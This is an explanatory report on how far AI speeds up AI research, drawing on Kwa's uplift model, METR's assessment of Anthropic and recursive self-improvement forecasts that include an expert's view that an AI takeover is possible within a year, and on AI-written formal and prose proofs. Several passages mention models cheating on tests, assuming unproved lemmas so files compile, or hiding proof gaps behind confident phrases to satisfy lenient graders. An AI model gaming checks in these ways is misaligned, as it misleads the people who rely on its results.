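Anthropic warned that its eightfold rise in code per engineer overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how large the real gain might be in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026). Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model known as Cobb–Douglas, a researcher's total output then rises by

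U = M^β

where M is the rise in code output and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The speed-up formula at the start of this section can't produce an eightfold rise in code output. It assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, so code output can rise only as much as research output does. If coding took up half of researchers' time, even instant coding would only double research output, and code output would double with it. An eightfold rise means either that researchers now use extra code in place of other work, for example by running more experiments, or that much of the extra code is worth little.

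Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work. If it replaces other work poorly, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast, researchers now spend 17% of their time on coding, and their total output is 2.75 times what it was. If it replaces other work very easily, coding is 4.2 times as fast, researchers spend 95% of their time on it, and their total output is 3.07 times what it was. The estimate of total output changes little because the effect of this assumption almost cancels out when code output has grown by a factor of about e² (7.4).

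Another version takes into account that AI speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. It gives a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion. The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, changes made with AI had between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines as changes made without it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long, the middle of that range, the eightfold rise in code per person shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to about twofold. But AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and longer code probably explains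 little of that rise. Researchers may also be writing code that is easy or fun to produce but adds little to the research, and the model can't account for that.

AI research needs computing power as well as labour, so if researchers produce 2.8 times as much, AI improves less than 2.8 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, as a rough rule, that the pace of research equals the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. By that rule, a labour speed-up of 2.8 makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a labour speed-up of about 3.5. Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress is therefore compatible with Kwa's estimate. The rule also implies that tripling computing power, which companies now do about once a year, makes research 1.6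 times as fast even without help from AI.

In March 2026, the median answer among Anthropic's staff was that AI had raised their own output fourfold. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, written at about that time, estimates that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.6.

By October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated their gain at about twelvefold on average, twice what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the twelvefold estimate were right, Anthropic's research would be nearly four times as fast under Greenblatt's rule.

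METR considers these answers very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. They came from informal polls on the company's Slack that people answered with little effort, and one person's gain does not necessarily carry over to the whole company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic counted one missing response as negative, and had recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

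### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how fast its models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best public evidence on the question.

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data that companies rarely show outsiders, including scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, and records of how much more efficient the training methods had become. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had declined a job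 offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, drawing partly on evidence it couldn't publish, judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

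The estimate of 1.9 depends on choices in the analysis, and Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 an underestimate.

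The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models it includes. The company reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that, from the public models alone, a reader could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Such a jump would matter less for the future than faster growth, because it brings future progress forward but can't continue at the same rate. Benjamin Todd leaned towards this explanation earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors and suggested it might be about five times larger. The unreleased models make a single jump a less likely explanation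 for the whole year, because they continued to improve at the faster pace.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute at a faster rate, but other changes to the way companies train models could have had a large effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI's own help probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

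For October 2026, METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, and stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's help alone makes development about 1.8 times as fast. By the formula at the start of this section, a company would get the same speedup by making half of its research work ten times as fast. The 1.8 figure is also close to the 1.77 obtained by combining Kwa's model with Greenblatt's rule. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both calculations use data from Anthropic, and they cover different months.

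AI helps mostly by assisting researchers. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life". METR's estimate of the acceleration may be too low if automation is advancing quickly, or if benchmark gains understate gains in real-world impact. The estimate may be too high if Anthropic's progress in the earlier period was unusually slow, or because AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check. In the tests described in the previous section, agents did much better on such tasks than on open-ended research.

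### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of performance, and details of what might slow progress down. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and many did.

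Because of the redactions, outside readers can evaluate the report's benchmark estimate but must rely on METR for most of the reasoning about causes and future progress. According to METR, most of the project's staff came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, but substantial uncertainty and internal disagreement remained even though they had seen the full evidence. They had reason to be sceptical at the start, because diminishing returns and the need for more chips make a large acceleration hard to achieve.

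Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but he considered the causes of the speed-up commercially sensitive and feared that publishing them would help others go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

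METR found that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" how much AI is speeding up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report contained a central estimate just under two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

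Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI speeds up its research, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 has little practical meaning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold, but that they posed a low catastrophic risk.

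### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In September, before METR's report came out, the technology forecaster Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that current evidence does not point to a sudden explosion. Naam calculated that even if AI did all the research, the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If Naam's measure of strength behaves like a/b, the ratio is now only 0.1 to 0.2. With b at 0.5 and a ratio of 0.2, if the first doubling of software took 12 months, the second would take about 16 and the third about 21. Naam still expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology, because money and chips also contribute.

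Naam cited OpenAI data showing that AI could automate only short pieces of research. He also argued that each gain in AI ability should speed up research less than the one before, and that further progress would need exponentially more chips and money. He saw no sign that overall progress had accelerated. METR's report is strong evidence against that last point, at least for Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about the others.

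The pace of progress can double even if a/b is below 1. When AI takes over work that people used to do, the supply of research labour grows very quickly, as if a company had hired thousands of researchers within a year, and progress speeds up for a while whatever the ratio. This can't be repeated once AI does almost all the work, and further acceleration then depends on the ratio or on buying more chips. METR measured a period in which AI was still taking over more of the work, so its figure can't show whether a/b is above or below 1.

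People who expect faster progress emphasise that nothing seems to be blocking it. METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would be significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident of this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that chips are already scarce. When security restrictions cut the computing power for its Astra models by 59% in a week, researchers moved chips to other models quickly enough to offset about 85% of the drop. To move that fast, they probably had a queue of experiments ready to run. If so, AI that writes code faster makes the queue longer, though it can also help by finding ways to run each experiment with less computing power.

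The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his argument on mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is good at, in which a very persistent worker finds many results that others have missed. The comparison works well for the speedruns in the previous section, where Claude Fable 5 kept improving a training program for more than a week. It works less well when the only way to test an idea is to train a large model, because checking a proof doesn't require a cluster of chips.

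Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause. These forecasts concern how much AI is speeding up its own development, which nobody has measured well. Anyone who assumes that a doubled pace will keep accelerating is assuming the point that Naam disputes.

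### Open forecasts of automated research

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September it said it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate. Even in October, agents succeeded on only 35% of OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours, so they must often fail on longer ones. OpenAI has met its goal if occasional success on tasks of several days is enough, but not if the system must finish most of its assignments, as an employer might expect of a human intern.

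OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI reports strong progress towards it. This target has no numerical threshold either, and OpenAI will again judge whether it has met its own goal.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because it assumed smaller gains from AI before coding was fully automated. After METR's report in November 2026, the group moved its estimates earlier again. Zvi disagrees with the group and puts the chance that an AI able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which implies that the group's figure is 50%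 or higher.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data in November to estimate a date for Claude leading the company's research and a later one for near-full automation.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| METR | No significant bottleneck to further progress seen, with low confidence | About October 2027 |
| Benjamin Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research is plausible | End of 2027 |
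| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all AI research, chance apparently 50% or more | End of 2027 |
| Zvi | The same, chance somewhat under 50% | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Naam | No sudden explosion to superintelligence "anytime soon" | None given |

Todd's extrapolation could fail because the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest, and they matter most for speed. If AI works ten times as fast as people, automating half of the research makes it 1.8 times as fast, automating 90% makes it 5.3 times as fast, and automating all of it makes it ten times as fast. The share of research that Claude leads could rise smoothly to 90% and then stall because Claude can't decide which experiments are worth running, leaving almost half of the possible speed-up unrealized.

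Deliberate delays could also make the dates in these forecasts wrong, even if the forecasters are right about the technology. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer while it secured its systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

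## Proofs that a computer can check

Checking a formal proof usually takes far less computing than testing an idea about training. This helps explain why AI has moved so fast in formal mathematics, where agents in 2026 finished translations that mathematicians had expected to take years. It can be harder to tell whether the theorem the computer accepted is the one people had in mind than to check its proof.

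### One theorem in Lean

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians later adopted it for proofs. In Lean, the theorem that two even numbers add up to an even number can look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a)
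    (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  omega
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. `Nat` means the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and ∃ means "there exists". The labels `hm` and `hn` mark the assumptions that m and n are each twice some number. The conclusion is that m + n is twice some number c.

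The last four lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, an instruction that changes the goal (what remains to be proved). The `obtain` lines name the two halves a and b. The `refine` line proposes a + b as the number c, which leaves the goal m + n = 2 × (a + b). Then `omega`, a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic, finishes the proof.

`omega` is a complicated program that could have bugs, but nobody has to trust it. Lean turns the four tactics into one long expression in a very small logical language, and a separate program called the kernel checks that expression step by step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing about the business and only checks that the accounts add up. If a bug in `omega` produced a faulty expression, the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks proofs written by an AI in the same way.

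### Learning from millions of attempts

Lean marks every attempted proof as a pass or a fail, so a training program can reward the passes automatically, and even an unreliable model can produce proofs to train on. If a model proves a certain theorem on 5% of its tries and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Lean identifies the successful proof, and training then makes its steps more likely, so the model does better on its next 50 tries.

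However, a pass or fail carries little information. A proof that fails at the last step gets the same result as a nonsensical one, and if every attempt at a theorem fails, the model learns nothing from it. Training therefore needs a huge number of problems at every level of difficulty. Mathematicians have written far too few formal statements for this, so developers use autoformalisation to make more.

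### Four ways to find a formal proof

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, builds a proof one tactic at a time. If there are 30 plausible tactics at each step, there are 30¹⁰, or about 600 trillion, possible ten-step sequences. A model that narrows the choice to three tactics at each step leaves 59,049 sequences to search.

AlphaProof's neural network takes the current goal as input and produces a probability for each tactic, along with an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program uses both to decide what to try next. Searches of this kind typically pick the tactic with the highest value of

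Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is how promising the tactic has looked so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of tries made from this goal, n is the number that used this tactic, and c is a constant. If c = 1 and N = 16, a tactic with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6 that the search has tried nine times gets 0.74. Another with Q = 0.6 and P = 0.1 that it has tried once gets 0.8, so the search tries that one next, although the network gave it a low probability. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, all of them need proofs, so AlphaProof scores the position by its hardest part.

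DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million informal problems into roughly 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof practiced by trying to prove or disprove each one. Bad translations did little harm, because a misstated problem still has a definite answer. For very hard problems, the system also generated many variants and trained on those first. AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

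A language model can also write the whole proof at once and then repair it. If the `refine` line above had proposed a + b + 1, `omega` would have failed, and the error message would have shown the equation that `omega` could not prove. The model would then try another number, much as a coding agent responds to a failed test. This takes fewer calls to Lean than a search does and lets the model plan several steps ahead. But if the whole approach is wrong, repairing one line at a time won't help.

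For theorems with long proofs, systems usually start with a plan, a list of lemmas (smaller theorems) that together imply the main one. They fill in each lemma's proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which lets the file compile despite the gap. Lean can then confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem before any of them has been proved. If a theorem needs ten lemmas and a model can prove each one on 30% of its tries, it would prove all ten in a single try about six times in a million. If it works on them separately, it needs about 33 tries in total, on average. If a lemma is false, no number of tries will prove it, and the system has to change the plan.

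General-purpose agents can now do all of this too, using Lean as they would any other programming tool. In a March 2026 talk titled *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described an AI with no special training in theorem proving that had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. In June, according to skybrian-links, Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, guided ChatGPT to a complete formalisation of a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

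### A correct proof of the wrong statement

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena Project to formalise mathematics, explains what a Lean check guarantees. His two-line example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But the code covers all natural numbers, including 0, so the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile, but Lean would reject any attempt to prove it.

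Errors that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. If an author adds the assumption m = n to the theorem about even numbers, Lean will accept a correct proof of something much weaker, that twice an even number is even. If the added assumption is impossible, such as m < 0, anything follows from it, so Lean would accept a proof that 1 = 2 under that assumption. An AI that can't prove a hard lemma can assume the lemma instead, and the file will still compile.

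Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. OpenAI released a large set of manuscripts in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result.

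A paper and its code can also differ when both are sound. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch doesn't invalidate the result, but a mathematician who reads the paper to understand the formal proof will be studying a different argument.

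People have to catch these errors by reading the formal statement, which can be long. Mathlib, Lean's library of human-checked mathematics, lacks many definitions that modern theorems use. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

### Gaps, bugs and independent checks

Lean's editor marks a theorem as finished even if it depends on another theorem whose proof is still `sorry`. Lean's official guide therefore recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every assumption that a theorem ultimately depends on. A finished proof should depend only on the three standard axioms of Lean's logic, and a leftover `sorry` shows up as a fourth.

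The guide recommends a stricter tool, comparator, for proofs that might be dishonest. Someone writes the statement in a separate place that the proof's author can't alter. Comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, checks that it proves exactly that statement, and runs it through the kernel. The guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones, which is reasonable given how often models cheat in other tests.

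The kernel itself can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The file had no gaps, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. According to de Moura, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug was fixed one hour after it was reported. Comparator would not have caught the false proof, according to the release note from Lean (2026). An independent kernel called nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one file could exploit both Lean's bug and a separate bug in nanoda. Checking with several kernels makes it much less likely that a false proof will be accepted, but does not rule it out.

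The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, has passed all of these checks. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean written with Claude, on 20 November 2026. The statement is a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, comparator confirmed that it proves that statement, every kernel accepted it, and it depends only on the three standard axioms. The proof is too long for any human to read in full, but nobody needs to read it all to know that the theorem is true.

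### Benchmarks and what replaced them

Researchers used to measure formal proving with miniF2F, a 2021 set of 488 problems, mostly from school competitions. An early system based on a language model solved about 29% of the test problems. In 2025 Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved 99.6%. The first systems tested on PutnamBench, a set of more than 600 problems from a hard American university competition, solved almost none of them in 2024. By the end of 2025, a later version of Seed-Prover had solved 88%. Another system, AxiomProver, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the 2025 competition itself, according to Lean's timeline.

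Researchers can learn little about today's best systems from either set. The organisation behind Lean now runs a leaderboard of harder theorems, chosen so that public models would be unable to prove most of them at launch. An earlier version of the list included the Gorenstein–Walter theorem, one of the results used in the classification of finite simple groups, and by October agents had formalised the whole classification.

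### The large projects of 2026

Three projects give an idea of the scale.

| Project | Month | Human source | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | September | Wiles's 129 pages and the work behind them | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | October | About 15,000 pages | 43.1 million |
| Stacks Project (Axiom) | November | 7,654 pages | 16 million |

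Buzzard began his own formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 and expected it to take years. In April 2026 he laughed when someone asked whether AI would help, de Moura told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*). Anthropic's agents then formalised the theorem in 11 days. It was the last open item on a list of 100 theorems that the field had used as a challenge for twenty years, according to Xena's *FLT*.

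In their first, failed attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and duplicated each other's work. They succeeded only after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, had designed for this purpose. It stores the project as a graph of statements linked by their dependencies. An agent can look up which statement to prove next, search in plain English for existing results, and build on a theorem without loading its proof. DAPLab (2026) argues that a proof of this size is too large and interconnected for any single agent.

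The only mathematical input from humans was an occasional instruction about what to do next. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output, or roughly 460 for each line of the final proof. A line of code is rarely more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the output must have been reasoning and discarded attempts. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the result, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal subscriptions. The theorem is that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

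The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents at a time translated the proof into a form a computer can check over 24 days. The translation exposed many errors in the published work. Most were minor, but the team considered 34 noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team had to find another route.

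The definitions behind Axiom's final statement take up about 5,600 crucial lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code had defined one of those groups wrongly, the list would probably be missing a real group, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning is weaker if a definition is too broad, because a list with extra entries would still contain every real group.

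The Stacks Project is a reference work on algebraic geometry, a field that formal libraries had barely covered. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that new work in the field can now build on a checked foundation. This benefit is clearer than a company founder's claim that her agents have acquired taste, which is hard to test.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

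Those projects checked mathematics that people had already done. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a new result, with a Lean proof, that answers a question about the most common method for solving planning problems.

Suppose a bakery wants to know how many loaves and cakes to bake with limited flour and oven time. Each limit rules out some plans, and the remaining plans form a polygon on a graph with loaves on one axis and cakes on the other. With a thousand products, they form a shape in a thousand dimensions, called a polytope. If profit is a fixed amount per item, some corner of the shape is always a best plan. The simplex method finds such a corner by moving along edges from corner to corner, improving the profit as it goes.

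The number of steps depends on how far apart two corners can be. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two farthest corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the diameter is at most n − d, where n is the number of facets, or flat sides, and d is the number of dimensions. A cube has 6 facets in 3 dimensions, so the bound is 3, and opposite corners are three edges apart.

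Francisco Santos disproved the Hirsch conjecture in 2010 with a polytope in 43 dimensions. In *A Formal Disproof of Hirsch Conjecture*, researchers later used Coq, another proof checker, to verify a counterexample of this kind by computing all its corners and edges. The original conjecture is still open in four dimensions, according to Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*. The counterexamples exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%, so mathematicians turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows the diameter to exceed n − d as long as it stays below some fixed polynomial in n and d, such as n³. If no polynomial is large enough, no rule for choosing the next corner can keep the simplex method's walk reasonably short on every problem.

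Experts had disagreed about whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that did not settle the question. OpenAI's disproof works even for polytopes with only twice as many facets as dimensions, the same ratio as a cube. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, which Kalai had chosen for another such collaboration.

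The result is stronger than the conjecture required. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the distances remain too long even if each move can jump between any two corners of the same small face (on a cube, a move could cross a square side diagonally). The face's dimension can grow with n, as long as it grows more slowly than any power of n.

Huiberts, a researcher on the simplex method, had not read the proof when she wrote this but believed it because of the Lean certificate. That seems reasonable, because the conjecture is about corners, edges and flat sides, and its formal statement should be much easier to check than one about the finite simple groups.

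She expects the disproof to have little practical effect. According to an AI system she asked, the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, so no computer could list its corners as the Coq check did for the earlier counterexample. Real simplex programs also shift the limits slightly, a trick called perturbation, so they don't follow the edges of the original shape exactly. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version of this runs in polynomial time. Together with that result, the disproof shows that perturbation provably makes the method faster.

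### Open forecasts

Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that AI will be able to help mathematicians formalise sketches of proofs by 2030. The forecast is still officially open, but Taylor and others already use AI for this. The predictions that came with this year's projects go further and have no dates. Anthropic expects that formal proofs will commonly accompany papers written for people. Buzzard sees the Fermat project as a big step towards automatically formalising the modern mathematical literature.

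A rough calculation suggests that writing the code would not be the main obstacle. Axiom's agents worked through about 625 pages of published mathematics a day. If mathematicians publish 100,000 papers a year, each 25 pages long, about eleven such efforts running all year could keep up. Someone would still need to confirm, for about 270 papers a day, that the formal statements match the ones the author wrote.

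## Proofs written for people, from competitions to open problems

Most mathematicians read and write proofs in ordinary prose, which no program can check the way Lean's kernel checks a formal proof. Models now write prose proofs faster than people can read them, so checking a proof is often harder than generating one.

### How a model finds a prose proof

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 6. The model first reasons at length, usually out of the reader's sight. It might try 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, notice that at least one of the three numbers is even and one is a multiple of 3, and check that this is enough to prove the claim. On a hard problem, it can reason for hours and abandon many arguments before writing a final answer that contains only the one that worked.

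A single attempt at a hard problem usually fails, so developers often run many attempts and have a model choose among them. If a question has a numerical answer, the system can pick the number that most attempts agree on. But two correct proofs may not share a sentence, so voting doesn't work for proofs. The model has to read each draft, look for gaps, and repair or reject it.

Generating many proofs and keeping those that pass a check works only as well as the check. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 100 are correct. If its check passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, 90 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones get through. A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 correct proofs and 9 wrong ones if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. But a model that misses a gap once will often miss it again, so repeated checks by one model help less.

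### What graders miss

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils, sets six problems over two days, each worth seven points, according to Scientific American. Human graders follow a marking scheme that gives points for partial progress. A contestant who proves a useful lemma might get two points, and one who finishes the proof with a small slip might get six. The organisers can write this scheme only because they already know a solution. For an open problem, experts have to follow every step of an unfamiliar argument, and they sometimes misjudge it. In February 2026 OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It first thought that its proof of one problem was probably right, but later concluded that it was wrong.

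Models can grade thousands of proofs cheaply, but they tend to be lenient. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared two grader models with human experts on the same olympiad proofs. The models gave points for unjustified steps and inflated scores by up to a factor of 20. Lenient grading is especially harmful in training, because a model rewarded for whatever the grader accepts can learn to cover a gap with a confident phrase instead of filling it.

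Developers can also train a model to check its own work. To build DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a checker on proofs that experts had scored. The checker lists the faults in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Another model checks that the faults are real, since the checker could otherwise invent them to seem rigorous. DeepSeek then rewarded the proof-writing model both for good proofs and for accurately assessing its own proofs, so admitting a gap earns a higher reward than hiding it. The method can't catch an error that neither the writer nor the checker can recognise.

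### The competition record

In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems from that year's US olympiad soon after the contest, before the solutions could have entered the models' training data. Human experts marked each proof out of seven, and the models averaged less than 5% of the points. They often dismissed the crucial step as trivial, or checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern continued.

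Four months later, unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the threshold for a gold medal. Both solved five problems and failed the sixth. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs. Three former medallists independently graded OpenAI's proofs and agreed on each score, but this is a weaker check because OpenAI chose them. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that the public model Grok 4 got only 11.9%, so most of the improvement was in systems that the public couldn't use yet.

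Both companies relied mainly on general methods. Google gave its system extra training on proofs, more thinking time, a set of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. OpenAI's core team of three researchers spent two months on the final push. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, they describe extending reinforcement learning to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

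In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% at that year's olympiad. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV. The contest can no longer separate the best systems from each other. It also tests a much narrower skill than research requires, because each problem has a solution that a very good teenager can find in about ninety minutes.

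### From known answers to open problems

In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how often the distance 1 can occur among points in the plane. Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten selected results on long-standing problems. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people prepared the manuscripts with the help of the model that had found the arguments.

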